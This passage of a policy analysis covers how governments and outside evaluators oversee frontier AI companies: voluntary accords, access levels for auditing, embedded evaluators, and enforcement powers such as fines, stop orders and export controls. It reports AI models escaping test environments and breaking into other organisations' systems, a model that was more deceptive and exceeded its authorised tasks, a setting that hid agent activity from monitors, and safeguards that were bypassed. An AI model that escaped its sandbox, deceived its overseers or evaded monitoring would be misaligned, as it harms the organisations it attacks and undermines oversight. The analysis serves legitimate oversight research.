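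AISI also has far more money and staff than the American centre, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of publicity or political support. The American centre may also have given companies and officials useful findings that never became public. Still, a shortage of staff can't explain why officials paid so little attention to tests the centre had already done. A body without legal powers depends heavily on its own government's support, which a new minister or president can withdraw much faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

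### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had reported that models reached beyond their test environments.

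The Accord is two pages long and commits each company to four layers of checks. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, particularly where they might help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff correct any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the wording of each layer.

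This is a sensible structure, and it covers remediation as well as testing. Its weakness is that the company's own directors make the final decision on whether a problem has been fixed. The Accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties for violations. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it doesn't appoint a government auditor or set a common method of testing. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply after doing very different amounts of work. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. By November his administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did.

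The US government obtained similar promises in 2023. Seven companies promised President Biden in July that they would test their models internally and externally before release, and eight more joined them in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The first seven included Microsoft and Amazon, neither of which signed the 2026 Accord. The Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its four layers into law. Unless Congress does so, developers can decline to sign or stop complying after they sign.

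Companies sometimes hold back a product without being ordered to. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The model had reportedly been more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

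This is evidence that a voluntary standard can stop a release, and the delay was presumably expensive. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. The news also came a day before the White House signing, when public pressure on the companies was unusually strong. We can infer little from this about what OpenAI would do under less pressure, or what a rival with lower standards would have done with the same model.

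### The case for voluntary arrangements

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that they can start quickly. Six companies accepted the Accord's four layers in a single document, while the bill to give CAISSI a legal basis has yet to reach the House floor. Britain's 1889 Act came 12 years after a royal commission recommended stronger powers over the railways. AI models change so quickly that an agreement can give testers access to some that a later law would miss.

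But a quick promise does not guarantee a quick correction. In 1877 the head of the Board of Trade sent the railway companies a circular saying that there was no reason for further delay over brakes, an MP recalled in Hansard after the Armagh rail disaster. The Board needed no Act of Parliament to send the circular, but twelve years later the Great Northern Railway of Ireland still did not have one suitable brake.

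Supporters also argue that people are more candid with someone who can't punish them. Some evidence comes from American railroads, where crew members told the FRA in a 2022 study that they often don't report fatigue because they fear retribution from their employers. A developer might likewise show AISI an embarrassing test result that its lawyers would keep from a regulator. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI's disclosures of incidents in 2026 are also encouraging, but they may not have been entirely voluntary, because California already required large developers to report serious safety incidents.

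A company may mislead officials even when they have almost no power over it, as the Somerset and Dorset did with its false return. Its managers had little to fear from either telling the truth or lying, and only an accident exposed them. A company's disclosures are more valuable when someone can check them, but under a purely voluntary arrangement, an AI company can refuse the check by limiting outside evaluators' access or by no longer using them.

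The argument for flexible standards is stronger for AI than it was for railways. In 1886 Pease told Parliament that companies were still comparing several kinds of continuous brake and that nobody had established which was best. If Parliament had chosen one in the 1870s, it might have chosen badly. AI testers know even less about which safeguards work, and a detailed law could require companies to keep running tests that were no longer useful.

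Waiting for agreement, however, meant that some railway companies had to fit the same carriage with two or even three different brakes so that it could run on other companies' lines. The 1889 Act required any brake to act instantly, work on every vehicle, apply itself if the connection failed, be in daily use, and be durable. Several designs could meet these conditions, so Parliament did not have to choose one. Parliament could write the conditions because engineers had spent years testing brakes and inspectors had spent years explaining why they failed. Nobody can yet write such a list for most of the dangers of frontier AI, and voluntary testing may be the quickest way to learn what should be on it.

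## What must evaluators be able to see?

Anyone who can send questions to an AI model can find out whether it gives dangerous answers. Finding out whether a company would notice its own models misbehaving requires much more access, including inspecting the company's computers and talking to its staff. Until 2026 hardly any outside evaluators had that kind of access, and those who have it now mostly get it on terms the companies set.

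Early evaluators of the leading models could usually only type in requests and read the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit, and later work on access builds on that paper. A model can receive so many different inputs that evaluators can try only a tiny sample, and they must guess which ones matter.

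Evaluators with black-box access can see only a model's inputs and outputs. Those with grey-box access can also see some of its inner workings, and those with white-box access can see all of them, including the weights, which are the parameters the model learned in training. Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documents and the results of the company's own tests.

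### Testing the model

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot refuses to help people build bombs. Outsiders without access cannot test that claim before the release. With black-box access, an evaluator can make the request in thousands of ways, including disguised ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it shows how the system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

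A refusal doesn't reveal what a model knows. To test a developer's claim that its model knows too little to help anyone make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs a version without safeguards. Developers can provide a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as black-box access. The paper adds that evaluators benefit from reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, because this can show whether the model failed at a task or declined to do it.

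Some claims concern behaviour that is too rare to catch by sampling. Suppose a developer says that a certain request produces a dangerous answer less than once in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 300,000 attempts without a dangerous answer to confirm this with 95% confidence. With grey-box access, the evaluator may be able to see the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If a dangerous answer opens with five particular tokens, and each has a 10% chance of following the ones before it, the evaluator can calculate from a few queries that the chance of that opening is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This covers only one wording, so the evaluator still has to add up the chances of other dangerous answers, but that is far more practical than sampling until one appears.

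A developer may also claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. To check this, an evaluator must be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If the knowledge comes back that easily, the developer had only hidden it. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count most of it as grey-box. An evaluation report should therefore list what the evaluators could do, not just name their level of access.

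Evaluators need white-box access to check claims about why a model behaves as it does. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that does not flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of honest answers. An evaluator who can see the model's internal activity can check whether it contains any trace of the user's politics, without which the model would have no basis for the flattery. The same approach could help check a more serious claim, that a model behaves no differently when it recognises a test. A model that behaved well only during tests would pass every black-box test it recognised. But methods for reading a model's internal activity are imperfect, so these checks may not give an answer.

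Black-box testing is still worth doing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks on language models were prompts written by hand, and AISI got past OpenAI's safeguards in about six hours. Once evaluators have found a serious fault, it hardly matters how little access they had. Deeper access matters most when the tests find nothing, because someone then has to decide whether the model is safe or the tests were too weak.

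### Checking the company

Other claims are about the company rather than the finished model, such as the claim that training never rewarded a model for deceiving people. A finished model may show no sign of a bad habit that was visible halfway through training, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Anthropic found that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could have taught the model to hide what it was thinking. To find such problems for themselves, evaluators need the training records, the scoring rules and copies of the model saved during training.

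Checking a company's security claims requires a different kind of access. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that it had mistakenly given some of its test machines internet access, and that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. An evaluator with access only to the models could not have found either weakness, because both were in the companies' test environments. Finding them would have required inspecting those environments or telling a capable model to try to escape from one.

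The same is true of claims about how a company uses its models before release. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. At Anthropic, an evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that changing one setting could disguise an AI agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. No second team tried to find the flaw from outside, so this doesn't prove that the evaluator had to be at Anthropic, but an outsider probably wouldn't have known which setting to change.

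Interviews can test a claim that staff review serious alerts quickly enough to prevent harm. The written procedure shows only what staff are supposed to do. An evaluator can ask several people what happened the last time an alert came in, then compare their answers with the logs to find out whether staff skip steps when they are busy. But interviews are also the easiest evidence for a company to undermine, because employees who fear for their jobs may say very little.

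### Access before a release

Evaluators had little access to unreleased models in the years after ChatGPT appeared. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and then seemed to lose its special access, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. By 2026 such testing was routine for some companies. METR lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

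Evaluators often have to hurry. Charnock and colleagues found from Anthropic's published report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with the model in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should get at least 20 working days for most evaluations. That would give a team of five at least 100 person-days, compared with fewer than 25 in under a week, so a rushed schedule can waste most of what a government gains by hiring more testers. In a week or two, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they can seldom design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Over a longer period, though, the developer may change the model so much that evaluators end up testing something different from what the public gets.

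The depth of access improved more slowly. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to models' inner workings, source code and training data as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Evaluators sometimes had to accept assurances instead of evidence. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. That assurance was better than nothing, but METR could not have used it to spot a mistake in OpenAI's tests.

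METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had much better access when they worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at the data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also estimated that about 10% of the AI agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of resets and early shutdowns. Better access could not have recovered records that OpenAI never kept, so an oversight body may also need to influence what a company records.

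### The EU's power to demand access

In the EU, developers no longer decide alone what a public body may see. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, through the EU AI Office, require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any other information needed to show that it follows the law. As Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

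Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough, or to investigate an EU-wide risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The wording looks broad enough to cover most of what Casper and colleagues asked for.

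The office began using Article 91 on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its powers took effect, when it sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. In early November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

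The Commission had to ask because it lacked an overall picture, even though companies must report serious incidents to it. Commission vice-president Virkkunen said that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A power to demand information gives officials only what a company already knows, so they have to look for themselves to find anything else.

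There is no sign that the office has used Article 92 yet. In early December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information and was assessing their replies, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Unnamed sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself.

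This caution is partly deliberate. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Four months is also a short time to judge a new regulator. But a developer could release a new model while the office was still reading answers about the last one, and a formal evaluation would need many of the 38 people on the office's AI safety team.

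### Inspectors who stay

Articles 91 and 92 give officials access to documents and models, but not a permanent place in the company's offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and federal regulations require the plant's owner to give them office space. Once inspectors have identified themselves and followed the security and radiation rules, the owner must immediately let them go wherever regular employees can. Employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

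Inspectors who work at the same plant for years may befriend the staff they inspect, or start to see problems as the operator does. The commission therefore normally moves a resident inspector to another site after seven years at most, even though it loses someone there who knows the plant well. An AI body might want to rotate its inspectors sooner because they would get close to a company's staff in less than seven years, but each new inspector would have to learn systems that change every few months.

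The commission has two resident inspectors at each of about 54 US nuclear plants. That makes about 108 people, or 8% of the 1,380 who work on operating reactors. The others include specialists who visit for particular inspections or analyse what the residents find. An AI body that put two people in each company without similar support would copy only the most visible part of the system.

Other regulators also watch companies continuously, but not always from inside. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. British bank supervisors usually work from their own offices, since they can read a bank's reports from anywhere. In each case, a team follows one company all the time and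 knows it well enough to notice when something changes.

Charnock and colleagues think AI companies need continuous assessment because their internal systems change so often. If a company gave its agents new tools or rewrote its monitoring software the week after an evaluator left, the evaluator's findings would be out of date. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as a temporary arrangement when evaluators are scarce. Evaluators could in theory do much of the work remotely, but a company can share its most sensitive systems more safely with someone using a company computer in its office.

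### Evaluators with "employee-like access"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to put independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. On 30 November, Amodei proposed making such access a legal requirement, along with compulsory testing and other measures. Evaluators would have nearly the same access as an employee, so they could check what safety measures a company has and how they work in practice, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

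The standard for evaluators' access resembles the one for nuclear inspectors, who can go where regular plant employees go. The access evaluators have received so far varies a great deal.

| Evaluator and company | Time in 2026 | People | What they could examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Three weeks, reported in March | 1 | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents | A report, with redactions |
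| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August | 2 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI removed |
| METR at Anthropic | From October, with no fixed end | 6 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Their own assessments, with an explanation of anything removed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months from November | 6 | Training records, unreleased models, test results and monitoring | Two reports, with limits on what they learn from staff |

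The October agreement with METR comes closest to Amodei's proposal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave the researchers laptops and office space and encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only certain information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. Other evaluators get less. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

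OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. OpenAI provides some valuable material, including saved copies of models from training, but the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators cannot read its internal Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour but got an assessment of one large training run. Transluce, which studies the quality of OpenAI's own tests, has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although such checks were the main reason for putting evaluators inside companies.

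The publication terms can also weaken a finding. Apollo may not publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which lets readers allow for the gap. But when METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring over the summer, they could publish only a summary of their 61-page internal report and could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

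Even the best terms don't solve the shortage of people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He said that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and that a small team could spend most of its time keeping up with them. Putting six people at each of ten developers would take 60 people. The EU AI Office's two most relevant teams have 72 between them, and the office would still need others to test models and enforce the rules.

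Some critics doubt that a larger team would be enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case checks may only give companies a stamp of approval, Common Dreams reports. This objection is strongest for predictions about future models and applies much less to a broken monitor or a test machine with an internet connection, which an evaluator can find and describe without settling deeper questions about AI.

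The present agreements are voluntary, so a law like the one Amodei proposes would make the biggest difference at companies that are reluctant to let evaluators in. The evaluators in the table all work for private organisations, so their access does not directly help AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office see more.

### What access costs

Companies worry most about their trade secrets. An evaluator in the office may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, and even grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design to someone who analyses its output probabilities. Information about how to get around a model's safeguards could also help criminals. Outside evaluators can be attacked too. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year and later probed its systems, though the key worked only for public models and METR believes no sensitive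 information got out.

Working on site reduces this risk. During the summer tests at OpenAI, staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Companies can also bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a time. For a year after they leave, some senior American bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they have supervised, and a similar rule could cover an AI developer's rivals. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk, since AI developers constantly recruit each other's researchers. An evaluator bound by a strict waiting period could therefore be less likely than an employee to take secrets to a rival.

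Background checks are reasonable for people who see dangerous biological information or the weights of an unreleased model, but someone has to decide who passes. Governments can reject individual International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. If AI companies had the same right, they could keep out the evaluators most likely to find problems. A public body could avoid this by having the government vet its staff, although waiting for clearance would make it harder to replace anyone who left.

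Evaluations also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. The Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI grew from two planned days on site to six. METR and Redwood had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and using AI to analyse them cost roughly $400,000. That is more than a technical employee costs CAISSI in a year, so a public body that gets this kind of access will need a computing budget as well as people. But the cost is small for a developer. OpenAI said the break-in itself had been very costly and had slowed its model development.

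The effect on employees who talk to evaluators is the hardest to measure. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the researchers, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator with a desk, a laptop and permission to interview anyone will learn little from people who think an honest answer could get them fired.

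## What powers make a company fix a fault?

Companies fix faults fastest when a regulator can stop them from selling or using a product until they do. Fines work more slowly, and a large AI company could earn more by breaking a rule than it would be fined. The European Commission can now order a developer to withdraw a model, though it has not yet done so. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it used an export law that Congress wrote for other purposes.

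### Orders in older industries

Safety regulators can issue many kinds of orders, from a deadline for repairs to a refusal to let a product onto the market. These orders differ in how much officials have to prove, how soon the company must obey, and whether it can carry on as before during an appeal.

| Order | Who must show what | When it takes effect | During an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement notice (Britain) | Inspector believes that someone is breaking safety law | After at least 21 days | The employer can wait for the ruling |
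| Prohibition notice (Britain) | Inspector believes that an activity risks serious injury | At once, if the inspector says so | The activity stays banned unless the tribunal suspends the notice |
| Emergency airworthiness directive (US) | Regulator finds a danger that other aircraft of the same design probably share | When the airline receives it | Airlines must comply unless a court steps in |
| Vehicle recall order (US) | Government must prove a safety defect if the carmaker contests it | After an investigation, often years | Repairs can wait for the court |
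| Nuclear shutdown order (US) | Regulator needs adequate evidence of danger | At once, if safety requires it | The reactor stays shut unless a hearing board sets the order aside |
| Refusal of a licence | Company must show that its product is safe | Before the first sale | The product stays off the market |

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets an individual inspector issue improvement and prohibition notices without going to court. Anyone who ignores one can go to prison for up to two years. In April 2013 inspectors on Chevron's Captain oil installation in the North Sea saw corrosion on the stairs and walkways to the helicopter deck, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. A tribunal cancelled the notice, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court agreed that the tribunal could consider the new tests. An inspector can therefore act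 on a reasonable fear, but a tribunal can cancel the notice if later evidence shows there was no real danger.

This power would suit some of the faults that AI companies had in 2026. For example, an inspector who found a company running hacking tests on a machine connected to the internet could stop the tests the same day, without first proving that anyone had broken a rule.

Aviation regulators can act almost as quickly. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type until airlines had inspected them, and airlines began flying them again about three weeks later.

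A regulator can act quickly and still require too little. In October 2018, a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that made airlines add instructions for pilots to the flight manual but required no change to the aircraft's software. In March 2019, a second MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA then grounded the model, later than many other countries did, and kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software.

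Carmakers are in a stronger position because they don't need approval before they sell a car. In 1983 the US government sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars from the 1980 model year, claiming their rear wheels could lock during braking. The government lost in 1987 and again on appeal in 1988, when the cars were eight years old. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, therefore has good reason to negotiate recalls instead of ordering them.

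NHTSA's negotiations with Tesla are the closest precedent for AI. The agency began investigating Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in August 2021, after cars using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis, but in December 2023 it agreed to recall about 2 million cars and repair them, mostly through a software update. Four months later NHTSA opened another investigation because some cars had crashed after receiving the update. The update reached drivers quickly once Tesla agreed to send it, but getting that agreement took 28 months, and NHTSA then needed staff to check whether the update had worked.

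Nuclear regulators can shut a plant because of how its staff behave, even if the equipment works. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The owner needed about two years to retrain staff and replace managers before it could restart a reactor.

Officials may hesitate to use such a severe power. In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of December so that workers could look for cracks. The commission had the authority to close the plant, but the owner wanted to wait until March, and the commission accepted mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's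 inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's costs had influenced the delay.

An oversight body that can refuse a licence has less to prove, because the company has to show that its product is safe. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, found the evidence of its safety inadequate. Under the law at the time, Merrell could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected, so Kelsey kept rejecting the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Doctors in Germany and Australia did not link the drug to severe birth defects until late 1961. If the FDA had needed to prove the drug was dangerous to block it, Americans would have been taking it for a year by then.

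### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of being caught × fine > gain from breaking the rule.

A hypothetical AI developer with $30 billion in annual revenue earns an average of $2.5 billion a month. It could release a model a month early by skipping a legally required safety test. The maximum fine under the EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $900 million. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the expected fine is $180 million. If the early release brings in a full month's revenue, the company comes out $2.3 billion ahead on average. Even certain detection would not deter it, because the $900 million fine is less than the $2.5 billion gain.

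A month's revenue overstates the gain, because the company has to pay for computing, its older models would have kept selling, and some customers would have waited. Even so, the fine deters the company only if the gain is under $180 million, about two days' revenue.

New York's RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. At the same 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $200,000, which this developer earns in three and a half minutes.

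Hiring more inspectors also deters companies more when the fine is larger. If extra staff raise the chance of detection from 20% to 40%, the expected cost of the EU fine rises by $180 million. The expected cost of New York's fine rises by only $200,000, which is probably less than one inspector costs in a year. New York would have to justify the extra inspectors by the faults they find, because they would add almost no deterrence.

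Companies care about more than money. A public finding of a violation could drive away a developer's customers and researchers, help people who sue it, and embarrass its directors. These effects may deter it more than a $1 million penalty would. But a fine cannot deter a company from taking a risk that would bankrupt it if it went wrong, because the company could not pay the fine.

If the regulator in the example could also issue a stop order keeping the model off the market for a month, a 20% chance of losing $2.5 billion in revenue would be an expected loss of $500 million, nearly three times the expected loss from the fine. The order would also give the company a reason to fix the fault quickly, because it would lose about $82 million in revenue for each day the repair took, whereas a fixed fine is the same whether the repair takes a week or a year.

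At Davis-Besse, for example, the commission fined the owner $5.45 million, but the two-year shutdown and repairs cost about $600 million. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-protection company Veeam, made a similar prediction about the EU AI Act. He said corrective orders would probably outnumber large fines in the first year, and an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a single penalty.

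A daily fine can create some of the same urgency if it is high enough. In September 2026, US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The maximum daily fine for one violation would be 0.3% of the hypothetical developer's daily revenue.

If a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator cannot use a stop order to recall the copies people have already downloaded. Stop orders also hurt customers who rely on the model for harmless work, which gives officials a reason to hesitate. A regulator whose only serious power is to withdraw a model may do nothing about moderate faults, so it needs milder orders as well.

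### What the EU can order

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

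Most of the burden of proof is on the Commission. Before it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk under Article 93, it must evaluate the model under Article 92 and find serious and well-supported grounds for concern. There is no sign that the EU AI Office has used Article 92 yet, so the Commission probably could not issue such an order now. The Act does not set the same condition for ordering a model's withdrawal, but an EU court would still expect evidence that such a drastic step was proportionate. How far the Commission can use Article 93 therefore depends on how many models the office's staff can test.

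A company that ignores an order under Article 93 risks the same 3% fine as one that withholds information or refuses access to a model. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must let it respond before imposing the fine. The company can then go to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the amount. An order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

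By early December 2026 the Commission had threatened orders and fines under these powers but had not announced any. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far it has only requested information, and even those requests were labelled "simple", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

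Four months without a fine is normal for the Commission. It opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under that law, €120 million, two years later. Christoph argues that the early cases still mattered because platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began to investigate. AI developers may react the same way. But a developer could replace its best model several times in two years, so a fine could come after people have stopped using the faulty one.

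Regulators also can't yet enforce the Act against some older models. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into line with it, according to WSGR Data Advisor. This delay matters less each month as companies retire those models.

The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. Soares reports that after the Commission announced its €890 million fine against Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. An order to withdraw a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger response. The researchers and campaigners who urged the Commission to use its powers early feared that this kind of pressure would make it hesitate.

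### What California and New York can order

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons and then skipped the test, it would break the law even if the model was harmless.

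But the company writes the framework itself. It can weaken its promises later if it publishes and explains the change, and nobody can use SB 53 to make a company delay a release or withdraw a model. The blogger Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. A developer can therefore put its more demanding promises in a voluntary policy and its easier ones in the document that a court can enforce.

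New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature passed a much stronger version in June 2025, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban before she signed the act that December.

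Losing the ban mattered more than losing the higher penalties. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a $10 million fine equals an expected loss of about 35 minutes of revenue, so the fine still would not have deterred anyone by itself. A ban would have given the state a legal argument for stopping a dangerous release. Under the final law, a developer that honestly reports a serious risk and releases the model anyway may have done everything New York requires.

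### The US export controls of June 2026

The fastest order that any government has given about a frontier model came from the US Commerce Department, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, soon found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration contacted Anthropic the next day and demanded that it fix the weakness or withdraw the models.

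That evening the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that promised a voluntary system and ruled out mandatory licences.

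On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department ended all restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added cybersecurity safeguards by then.

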